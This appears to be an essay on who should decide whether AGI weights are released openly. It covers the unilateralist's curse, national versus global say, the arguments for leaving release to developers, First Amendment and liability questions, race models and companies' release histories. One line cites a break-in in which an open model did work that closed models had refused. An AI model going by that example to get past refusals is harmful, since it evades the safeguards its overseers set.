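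Developers' biased judgment needs a check, but a public vote is only one option. Courts could make developers pay for more of the harm, which would raise χ, and independent testers could examine models before release. Liability would do little about the worst cases, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Public officials also have interests of their own, including ties to the companies they regulate. Developers' bias is therefore a reason not to let them decide alone, but it does not show who would decide better.

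### Many independent deciders

Even developers who cared only about the common good would release harmful models too often if each could act alone, because the developer with the most favourable estimate of the consequences would decide for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who has most overestimated the item's value.

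Suppose several developers have equally capable models, and publishing one would be harmful, with a true value of −1 that nobody knows. Each developer estimates this value with a random error, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A developer publishes if its estimate is above zero, so it wrongly publishes if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 16%.

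With five developers, the probability that all of them hold back is 0.84^5, or 42%, so the probability that at least one publishes is 58%. With ten developers, it rises to 82%. In general, if V is the true (negative) value and F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, the probability that at least one of N developers publishes is 1 − F(−V)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows.

If the five instead vote and accept the result, a harmful release requires at least three of them to make the same large mistake, and its probability falls to about 3%.

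Giving each developer a veto creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken developer can block a good release. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can stop a resolution. If publishing has a value of +1, each of the five developers has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, and there is a 58% chance that at least one blocks it. A majority vote would wrongly block it only about 3% of the time.

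Open release is permanent, which is a reason to require more than a bare majority. If four of the five had to agree, the probability of a harmful release would fall from 3% to 0.3%, but the probability of blocking a good one would rise from 3% to 18%. If good and harmful releases were equally likely, the stricter rule would be worth having only if a wrongful release did more than about five times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, as it plausibly would if it led to an engineered pandemic.

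These figures assume that the developers err independently. Real developers read the same benchmark results and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. The table shows what happens when the correlation between any two developers' errors is 0.5, and when their errors are identical.

| Rule | Mistake | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
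|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer decides | Harmful release | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Any of five can publish | Harmful release | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| Any of ten can publish | Harmful release | 82% | 54% | 16% |
| Majority of five | Harmful release | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| Any of five can veto | Good release blocked | 58% | 41% | 16% |

Correlation between developers' errors weakens the unilateralist's curse, and it also makes voting less useful. If all the developers made exactly the same error, they would all make the same decision, and it would not matter which rule they followed.

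A vote among developers can cancel out their separate errors, but not a bias they all share, such as a financial interest in release. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that general optimism raises the risk of a harmful action independently of the curse. Suppose that commercial interest pushed every developer's estimate up by 1. Each would then have a 50% chance of favouring the harmful release. A majority of five would approve it 50% of the time, and at least one of the five would favour it 97% of the time. This is a reason to include people who do not stand to profit.

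The curse supports making a single decision that binds everyone, but it alone gives no reason to prefer a democratic one. Bostrom and colleagues observe that letting the tallest person decide would also remove the curse, since only one person's error would then count. In the example, this would cut the probability of a harmful release from 58% to 16%. Determining who should take part in the decision requires the argument from exposure.

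Developers could also correct for the curse without consulting each other, by publishing only when their estimate is well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when true values are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two developers and 1 for four. This reduces the losses considerably if every developer does it, but one that ignores the threshold can still make the decision for everyone by publishing.

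Something like the curse has already happened in AI on a small scale. Google researchers developed a technique for imitating styles in generated images and withheld the code because malicious people might use it to mislead viewers. Seger and colleagues report that within 11 days one person had reproduced the technique on the open model Stable Diffusion and published the result.

Armstrong accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions usually contain the problem. A chemist who finds a promising but possibly harmful molecule should normally pass it on, because someone will probably detect the danger during the years of trials that follow. He considers the curse most serious for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he named future AI as an example of all three. Open release fits his account well, because nobody can withdraw the model afterwards.

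*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on an internet forum, objects that people who defied the consensus, such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, have done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may not favour conformity. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. But Bostrom and colleagues add that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider electorate, including the public from whom the papers were hidden, might have supported him. The forum essay accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether publishing an AGI is more like sharing a weapon or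 challenging a mistaken orthodoxy.

The model also assumes that the developers want the same thing and differ only in their estimates. If one values national independence and another values preventing misuse, they may disagree even with perfect information, and there is no single true value for them to estimate. A vote can still settle such a disagreement fairly, but by compromising between values rather than averaging out mistakes.

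### Who counts as society?

An open AGI could harm people all over the world, but no global electorate exists. The philosopher Robert Goodin argues from the all-affected principle that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them, though few governments would agree to that.

Letting only the capable developers vote would be much simpler, since they are easy to identify. Bostrom and colleagues see two problems with it. Two out of three developers could approve a step that almost all of the millions of people it affects would reject. The vote would also exclude anyone who could have built such a system but chose not to because they thought it dangerous, so it would favour the enthusiasts. On the other hand, it may be unfair to give a vote to a party that intends to ignore the result.

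Outsiders may also lack the information to judge. The 2013 paper gives the example of scientists who know how to make HIV spread through the air and cannot fully explain the danger without revealing the method. Sharing the relevant information is easier with AI, because testers can tell the public what a model can do without publishing its weights. A parliament or citizens' assembly could use those results.

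People not yet born will also live with a permanent release, and nobody can consult them. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* argues that, in the relevant sense, people alive today cannot affect those who live several generations later, so leaving them out does not violate the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. It adds that the present generation still has to make moral decisions about the future. Any electorate deciding whether to release AGI would have to make such decisions too.

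### May a national majority put foreigners at risk?

Suppose the parliament of a country with a leading developer holds a fair vote and approves open release. Fung and Gray discuss a similar case from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. This benefits some countries but brings worse storms to others. Even if most Americans approved, the all-affected principle would give people in the harmed countries a say.

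Stilz objects that a self-governing people shares priorities and a political will, and that giving outsiders influence can undermine its self-government. Laura Valentini was affected by Brexit but could not vote in the referendum because she was not a citizen. She believes that being affected was not enough by itself to entitle her to influence, but that contributing to the country's cooperative arrangements entitled her to some. By that standard, a foreigner whose hospital is attacked with an open model would usually have no claim to vote on the model's release. Valentini still holds that political decisions should take the interests of those they affect into account almost everywhere.

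A national majority can have legitimate authority over its own developers without the consent of anyone else. But self-government covers a people's own affairs, and it is hard to count exposing other populations to a pandemic as one of them. At a minimum, the country should warn foreigners, hear their objections and give their losses the same weight as its own. The same duty applies when a government restricts access, as the United States did with Mythos, because foreigners may then face attacks without the best defences.

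National decisions also recreate the unilateralist's curse between states. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if everyone only obeys national law, the country that views a project most favourably is the most likely to allow it. If five governments could each authorise a harmful release and made independent errors of the size in the example, there would be a 58% chance that at least one would authorise it.

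### Has society already decided by choosing a market?

Companies operate under property, contract and liability laws that legislatures made and can change. So a defender of the present arrangement could say that society has already decided collectively to leave release to the market. This is sometimes true. European legislators considered the question when they exempted open models from some of their rules, and their voters can ask them to revise that choice.

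Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich, whose work Fung and Gray summarise, examine a similar defence of private charities. In a just society, a charity could tell the people it helps that they had a say through the laws that govern charities. A foundation working abroad cannot tell this to people who had no vote on those laws, and a Chinese or American developer cannot tell it to most of the people who would be exposed to its AGI.

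The fact that a society accepted a market's general rules is also weak evidence that it accepts a new danger nobody had in mind when making them. This matters less for ordinary products, because a legislature can wait for evidence of harm and then ban or recall them. But it can't recall open weights, so it can change its mind only until the first sufficiently capable model is published.

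## What is the case for leaving it to developers?

Even if people at risk from AGI deserve a say in its release, a public body acting for them could choose badly. It might know too little, impose a single mistake on everyone, favor the largest companies, punish the government's critics or act too late. In the United States, some defenders of developers' freedom add that the Constitution protects publishing model weights.

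### What developers know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners decide badly because the knowledge they need is scattered among people on the spot. An AI developer's staff know what went into the training data, how earlier versions behaved and which stronger model is coming next. OpenAI knew, for example, that it had halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, which an outsider could hardly have worked out from the weights.

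Legislators also misunderstand how open models work. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) says that safety proposals too often assume that one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. If a law based on this assumption required the developer to prevent misuse of every copy, it would in effect ban open release.

However, a developer can know its model well without knowing what releasing it will do. The effects depend on attackers' methods, hospitals' defences and the speed of vaccine production, and governments often know more about these than an AI company does. A regulator can also run its own tests, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, or require developers to disclose what they know. Slater reports that in California, open-source developers pointed out the mistaken assumptions to lawmakers, who changed their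 bills without abandoning the safety goals. He warns that this takes technical and legal expertise that open-source communities do not always have.

The developer's advantage is also less useful for the most important releases. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes holding open models back, but accepts that a model at the frontier may carry unfamiliar risks. The company that built the first AGI would know it better than anyone else, but would have no experience of what happens when one is released openly.

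### Several policies or one

If developers choose different release policies, everyone can compare the results and copy the best. If they must all follow one rule and it is wrong, they all make the same mistake, with no alternative to compare it with. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a similar case for having both open and closed models. It cites the Hugging Face break-in, in which an open model did work that closed models had refused. A rule that kept every capable model closed would have removed that option.

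However, companies' release policies are not separate experiments. Unlike a treatment in a clinical trial, which affects only the patient who receives it, one company's open release exposes everybody, including the customers of the four companies that held back, and nobody can end the experiment by withdrawing the weights. Varied policies are most informative when the models are weak enough for people to survive a mistake. A collective rule could therefore permit open release below a capability threshold that changes as evidence comes in.

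### Rules that favour incumbents

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks and other critics fear that safety rules for open models would entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release anything, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Mandatory testing could have this effect, since a university team could not afford a test on the scale of OpenAI's for gpt-oss.

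Mike Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, directs the charge at Anthropic. He notes that Anthropic has never published a model's weights, and that it was the only leading American laboratory that had not signed Nvidia's letter after OpenAI and Google added their names. His headline accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". He also objects to calling distillation theft, since Anthropic trained its own models on other people's writing and paid a large settlement over pirated books. Masnick expects open models to become basic infrastructure, as Linux did for the internet, and thinks American restrictions would only ensure that this infrastructure came from other countries.

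A company can profit from a rule that the public also needs, so Anthropic's interest does not show that its proposal is wrong. The large laboratories also disagree about regulation. Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that includes independent tests every six months, public reports and civil penalties, while OpenAI endorsed a version without them. Those duties would burden Anthropic too. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of capture by exempting weaker models and having a public laboratory do the testing for free. Large companies would still have influence if there were no rules, since they can lobby against introducing any.

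### Political use of the power to stop a release

A government that can block a model can use that power against a company it dislikes. In 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a national security risk after it refused his demands about what its Claude models should do, as Techdirt's *Pete Hegseth And His Department Of Unconstitutional Revenge Lose Again In California* (2026) recounts. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, and Anthropic won again in the same court in August. But in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dispute was about supplying the government, but officials could use a release licence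 against a developer in the same way.

Secret rules make such abuse harder to detect. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto American licensing system. By mid-October, the Trump administration had not published the system's framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who argued after the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it.

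Government control over release is more dangerous under a dictatorship, because the regime would have strong reason to deny open models to its opponents. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* calls these models the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism.

But American officials took these steps without a licensing law, so leaving release to developers did not keep the government out. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June order "entirely arbitrary", but also says private companies should not decide what risks society bears. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, sees merit in reviewing the largest models if the procedures are formal and hard to abuse. A law with published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would leave officials less discretion than they have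 now. However, it would also give every later government a permanent agency it could use to pressure developers, and no procedure can fully protect against a government that ignores its courts.

### Speed

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Open models now trail closed ones by only a few months, so a legislature that debated each model separately would finish long after the weights were public.

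Legislators can avoid this by setting the standard once and leaving a regulator to apply it. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, which shows that testers can sometimes keep pace. Officials can act even faster. According to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department can impose an export licence requirement on a company immediately by sending it a letter, without the public consultation that new rules normally require. But such a letter is quick because it skips the steps that protect companies from arbitrary treatment. A law that sets firm deadlines in advance would be somewhat slower but would give companies that protection.

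Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* favors waiting for problems to appear over spending political effort on an immediate ban, because closed models are about six months ahead of open ones and should give warning of the danger. This is reasonable while the lag lasts. It would fail if the developer of the first AGI released it openly at once, because no earlier closed model would have given a warning.

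### Is publishing weights protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech. Courts could use it to strike down an American restriction on open release, no matter how many voters supported the restriction. The amendment does not bind the EU or China.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, challenged export controls on encryption software in the 1990s under the slogan "code is speech". It now applies the same principle to language models, arguing that free expression requires access to them. The Abundance Institute told the US government in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power over the publication and use of open models. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) defends the related view that a model's output is speech, because the alternative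 is to let the government decide what AI may say.

The encryption cases support part of this argument. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the form that people write and read. The government treated encryption as a munition and told him he needed an export licence. Three such cases, and a later one about software for unlocking DVDs, had mixed results.

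| Case | What the court decided | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| *Karn* (1996) | Assumed that source code was speech but upheld the export limit | An appeals court sent the case back after the rules changed |
| *Bernstein* (1999) | Two of three judges found the licensing of encryption source code unconstitutional | The court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing, and new export rules then overtook the case |
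| *Junger* (2000) | Source code is protected speech | Whether the export rules were lawful |
| *Corley* (2001) | The DVD code was speech, but the government could restrict it because of what it did | How far this reasoning extends to other software |

The rulings support the claim that source code can be speech well, but they do not establish a right to publish software regardless of what it does. The Supreme Court never heard the encryption cases. The *Bernstein* judges also declined to rule on object code, the version of a program that a machine runs and people rarely read.

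Weights resemble object code more than source code. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Nobody wrote the numbers that make up a model or can read them as an argument. But researchers study weights to learn how models work, so publishing them can communicate a scientific result. A government could restrict the weights of a dangerous model and still protect some of that communication by leaving the developer free to publish papers about it.

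Even if weights are speech, a court must decide how strong a justification the government needs for restricting them. Strict scrutiny requires a restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, while intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a reasonable fit between the rule and its purpose. One article in Lawfare argues that rules on language models warrant strict scrutiny. Peter Salib, a law professor, considers AI outputs unprotected in themselves and compares regulating AI to regulating loudspeakers, which help people speak and so receive weaker protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also predicts lenient review, often under intermediate scrutiny. Preventing an engineered pandemic would surely count as a compelling interest, so a narrow restriction might survive either test.

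Courts are also especially suspicious of prior restraints, in which the government stops a publication before it appears instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They classify a limit on open release as an administrative prior restraint that courts would probably permit, though they think Congress would have to legislate first. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is more doubtful and concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to restrict open release.

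American regulators may also find it harder to make developers share what they know if a constitutional challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI succeeds. xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, but said xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", Lawfare reported.

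In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. These protections would give a licensing law a better chance of surviving if the Supreme Court later ruled that weights were speech, and would limit political abuse even if it ruled otherwise.

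Such protections could follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required the censor to act within a short, fixed period, go to court to justify a ban and bear the burden of proof there. An AGI regulator might, for example, have 60 days to test a model and then have to persuade a judge that releasing it was too dangerous. If the regulator missed the deadline, automatic release would protect the developer from indefinite delay, but it would make an irreversible step depend on whether the regulator had enough staff. A brief extension that only a judge could grant would be safer.

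### Three ways of leaving it to developers

"Leaving it to developers" can mean having no rules. A developer could then publish an AGI whatever the consequences, and people harmed by it would have no claim against the company. Few people in the debate defend this. Nvidia, for example, accepts targeted measures against real risks in its letter.

A more common position is that the company should choose its release policy, subject to the same general law on fraud, competition and negligence as any other business. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) applies this to the complaint that Chinese companies are dumping free models on the American market to destroy competitors. It argues that the government should bring an ordinary trade case, with evidence of underpricing and injury. It says the case would be unlikely to succeed, because predatory pricing usually pays only if the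 seller can raise prices later, which is hard to do after giving the product away.

A third possibility is a legal presumption in favour of openness, under which a developer may publish unless the government proves that the danger is too great. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, came close to this in its 2024 report on open weights. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence of risk and to restrict models only if the evidence justified it. A presumption is still a form of collective decision, because the government can stop a release.

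The safe-harbour proposal in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* also favours openness, but as a condition of legal protection rather than a presumption. The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate against security threats. Felstead (2025) explains that fear of antitrust action may deter even useful cooperation on safety, because sharing information or jointly limiting output can look like cartel behaviour. Under the proposal, a laboratory that claimed the protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once they passed independent risk evaluations.

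Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer want American open releases to be regular enough for other companies to plan around. They expect competition between the firms that host the models to push prices towards the cost of computing. Their proposal would take some of the decision away from developers, since a participating company could not keep everything closed, and a model would have to pass the evaluation before publication. A company that valued secrecy more than antitrust protection could stay out. Because a company could also stay out to publish without being tested, the proposal is better at encouraging safe releases than at preventing dangerous ones.

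### When a stranger uses a downloaded copy

If general law applies and the company chooses its own release policy, liability is the main safeguard. The company can publish without permission, but the prospect of paying for harm should make it careful. This works best when a company sells a product that fails and the customer sues.

Suppose instead that a criminal downloads an open model, trains away its safeguards and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The criminal is liable but may be abroad, unknown or penniless, so the hospital sues the developer. The model's licence may disclaim all responsibility, but the hospital never agreed to it. Under ordinary negligence law, the hospital would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm.

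The hospital may be unable to prove which model the attacker used, because the model ran on a private machine and the developer has no logs. If it can prove this, the developer may reply that the attacker could have used a rival's open model instead, or that the attacker's changes made the model a different product. Courts also often hold that a defendant isn't responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime unless the crime was foreseeable. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that even ordinary use of open models poses significant and foreseeable risks, and a court that agreed might hold the developer responsible. Congress could also shield developers, as it shielded gun makers in 2005 from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their products.

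Victims must overcome all of these obstacles to be compensated, so the probabilities multiply. In the earlier example, an open release earns a company an extra $100 million and does $1 billion of extra harm. Suppose victims have a 50% chance of identifying the model, a 30% chance of then winning in court and a 50% chance of collecting the money. The company should expect to pay 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5% of the harm. That is $75 million, so it would still gain $25 million on average from publishing.

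Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, might raise a victim's chance of winning to 90%. The expected payment would then be $225 million, and the company would hold the model back. But strict liability could also lead a company to withhold a model that would do far more good than damage, because a company that gives a model away would have to pay for all the harm but collect little of the benefit to others. Compulsory insurance would help some victims collect, but an American hospital would still struggle to enforce a judgment against a developer in Beijing.

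### Which arguments rule out a collective decision?

A well-designed public process can address most of the arguments for leaving the decision to developers. A regulator can obtain developers' knowledge, allow different policies for weaker models, pay for small developers' tests and work to a deadline. The fear that a government would abuse its power over release for political ends is harder to address. It justifies published criteria and independent courts in a democracy, but in a country without either, it is a reason to oppose giving the state any such power.

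The free-speech argument rules out every collective restriction only if the right to publish weights is absolute, and even strict scrutiny allows some restrictions on speech. The argument also doesn't rule out a collective decision in favour of openness, such as the European exemption for open models. But it could prevent the US government from forcing a developer to publish, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech.

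## Does competition lead to closed release?

If governments leave release to developers, the developers' incentives will determine whether AGI is released openly. Theory and the record of the past decade support the prediction that the leading company will stay closed and a company some months behind it will publish its weights. This is narrower than the common prediction of a closed race, in which every company hides its work and nobody publishes weights.

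### A race in which caution costs speed

Companies in a race may take fewer precautions than any of them would like. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. In the model, several teams compete to build an AI so powerful that only the first one matters, which is a stronger assumption than that they are building AGI.

Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The smaller µ is, the less capability decides the race and the more a team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions.

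A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If n teams are equally cautious, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But if it would have won anyway, it has only made disaster more likely by ε. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), capped at 1, which is total safety. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution, while five choose s = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Each of the five has less to lose by cutting safety because it was less likely to win anyway.

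If everyone's capability is public, the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, determines the outcome. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so it values winning at no more than s − Δ. It values letting the leader win at s(1 − e). The second team stops trying to overtake when these values are equal, at s = Δ/e. A leader with a margin of 0.3 can therefore maintain a safety level of at most 0.3 without being challenged when e is 1, but 0.6 when e is 0.5.

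The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 2:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge of their own and their rivals' capabilities raises the danger because it lets teams see when to take risks. A team that knows it is weak expects to lose if it plays safe, and a team that knows a rival is close has to worry about being overtaken. More teams usually raise the danger too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

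Publishing an advanced model would change several of these quantities. It would bring in teams that could never have trained such a model, shrink the leader's margin and show everyone what the publisher can do, which all tend to raise the risk. But it might also lower enmity, since Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology as one way rivals could build trust.

Real companies have more room to be cautious than the teams in the model, because second place still earns money, and because customers and regulators punish recklessness. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports two recent examples of restraint. OpenAI said in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January. When two leading developers slow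 down at about the same time, each loses less ground to the other than if it had slowed down alone, but both lose ground to all other developers.

### What openness does to a leader's options

A leading developer needs a margin over its rivals to be careful, and openness can remove that margin. Bostrom made this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) about superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than AGI. By openness he mainly meant prompt publication of source code, algorithms and research ideas. If everyone has those, developers differ only in computing power and data, and more of them can work close to the frontier.

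The leader then loses the option of pausing. Suppose a safety method takes six months to design and test, and this work can start only once the rest of the system is finished. A company with a year's lead could do the work and still be first, but one with two months' lead would be overtaken by a less careful competitor. AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so a six-month pause would use up most or all of that lead, and a closed rival might be even closer.

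A leader in a tight race also risks losing its lead if it adopts safety measures that reduce performance. Bostrom gives the example of a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A company far ahead could use the slower system for a while and look for a faster safe method. If many companies were close behind, at least one would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards, much as in the unilateralist's curse.

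Openness does have a political advantage, because a tighter race makes it harder for one developer to monopolise advanced AI. But Bostrom points out that openness could also help a small group win. If AGI needed only one more idea, a tiny team that found it could add it to everything others had published, whereas in a closed world the team would have to discover the rest itself. He favours openness about safety methods and developers' goals, which lets outsiders help and supervise without giving rivals much.

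Published weights reveal less than Bostrom had in mind, since they don't include the training methods or the data. Today they give a rival a finished model to study, adapt and distil. An AGI could also do most of an AI researcher's work, so publishing its weights would immediately give every rival with enough computing power the equivalent of a large research staff. Bostrom's argument therefore applies more strongly to publishing an AGI than to anything companies have published so far.

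### One leader and one follower

Suppose two companies have strong models and one is ahead. The leader earns 10 if both stay closed, 6 if only the follower publishes, and 3 if it publishes its own model. The follower earns 1 if it stays closed and 3 if it publishes.

| | Follower stays closed | Follower opens |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader stays closed** | Leader 10, follower 1 | Leader 6, follower 3 |
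| **Leader opens** | Leader 3, follower 1 | Leader 3, follower 3 |

Whatever the other does, the leader does better by staying closed and the follower does better by releasing its model openly. The leader therefore sells access to the best model while the follower gives away the second best.

A company can earn more by giving a model away. Few customers will pay for the second-best model, but many will use it if it is free, and the tools they build around it make them likely to adopt its successor. Wide use also attracts investors. Bostrom describes two further benefits. Talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publication builds their reputations. A company can also profit from owning something that becomes more valuable as the free product spreads, as a software firm does when it gives away a program and charges for support. In AI, that asset might be a cloud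 service or a chip business, which helps explain why Nvidia campaigns for open models.

The follower also takes 4 away from the leader. That money doesn't go to the follower, but the leader would have spent some of it on training its next model.

If the follower had stayed closed, the two companies would have earned 11 between them instead of 9. The leader could pay the follower 3 to stay closed, leaving the leader with 7 and the follower with 4, and both would be better off. Customers would lose the free model and people at risk from its misuse would be safer, but neither group would have had a say in the agreement.

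The table excludes effects on outsiders. The follower would still publish if its release did them 20 units of harm, and the leader would still keep its model closed even if releasing it would do them 20 units of good. The companies could therefore make the best or the worst choice for society for the same reasons.

### How companies have chosen

OpenAI promised openness when it was founded in December 2015. Elon Musk, one of its founders, said at the time that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI" (quoted by Bostrom). Privately, the founders already expected OpenAI to become less open. In a January 2016 email, which OpenAI published eight years later, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because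 it helped with recruitment.

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then published it nine months later. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API, saying that sales would fund its research, that few others could run so large a model, and that an API made misuse easier to stop. In 2023 it withheld even the size of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. Commercial and safety reasons both favored holding back each time, so we can't tell from OpenAI's history which mattered more.

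OpenAI's return to open weights fits the two-company example better. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek published its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. OpenAI published gpt-oss that August, two days before it launched the closed GPT-5. A leader loses little by opening a model that doesn't compete with its best one, and it can win back some of the users it has lost to open rivals.

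Meta released its models openly while it was behind its competitors. When it published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business. He also wrote that he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's rules for phones. The Llama 3.1 licence still required the largest technology companies to ask Meta's permission before using the model. A year later, after hiring a costly team to pursue superintelligence, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. In April 2026 the team launched its first model, Muse Spark, and kept it closed.

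The French company Mistral has moved from open release to closed release and back. It became known in 2023 for posting model weights that anyone could download. In 2024 it released its flagship model without the weights, on the same day it announced a partnership with Microsoft. In December 2025, when it was well behind the leading developers, it published the weights of a new flagship.

| Company | Examples of open releases | Examples of closed releases |
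|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2 (2019), gpt-oss (2025) | GPT-3 (2020), GPT-4 (2023), GPT-5 (2025) |
| Meta | Llama 2 (2023), Llama 3.1 (2024) | Muse Spark (2026) |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B (2023), Large 3 (2025) | Large (2024), Medium 3 (2025) |
| Baidu | Ernie 4.5 (2025) | Ernie 4.0 (2023) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 (2025), Qwen4-35B-A3B (2026) | Qwen3-Max (2025) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (2025), K3 and K3.1 Pro (2026) | Early Kimi chatbot (2023) |

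A company's position in the race explains most of this table, but beliefs and business models evidently matter too. Anthropic trailed OpenAI in 2023 but still published no weights. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that allows almost any use, even though the model came close to the best closed reasoning models of its day.

### Why Chinese companies publish weights

Most of the strongest open models now come from China. *Red Lines* (2026), an American think-tank report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish the weights of highly capable systems. Some started with closed models. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, Baidu had a closed strategy before it began to publish some of its flagship models. Moonshot started with a closed chatbot and turned to open weights after DeepSeek's success.

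DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave his reasons for openness in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves. He thought secrecy gives only temporary protection when a technology is changing fast, and that a company's lasting advantage is what its staff have learned. He also said that publishing brought respect and helped to attract talent. Bostrom and Sutskever had described much the same recruiting motive years earlier.

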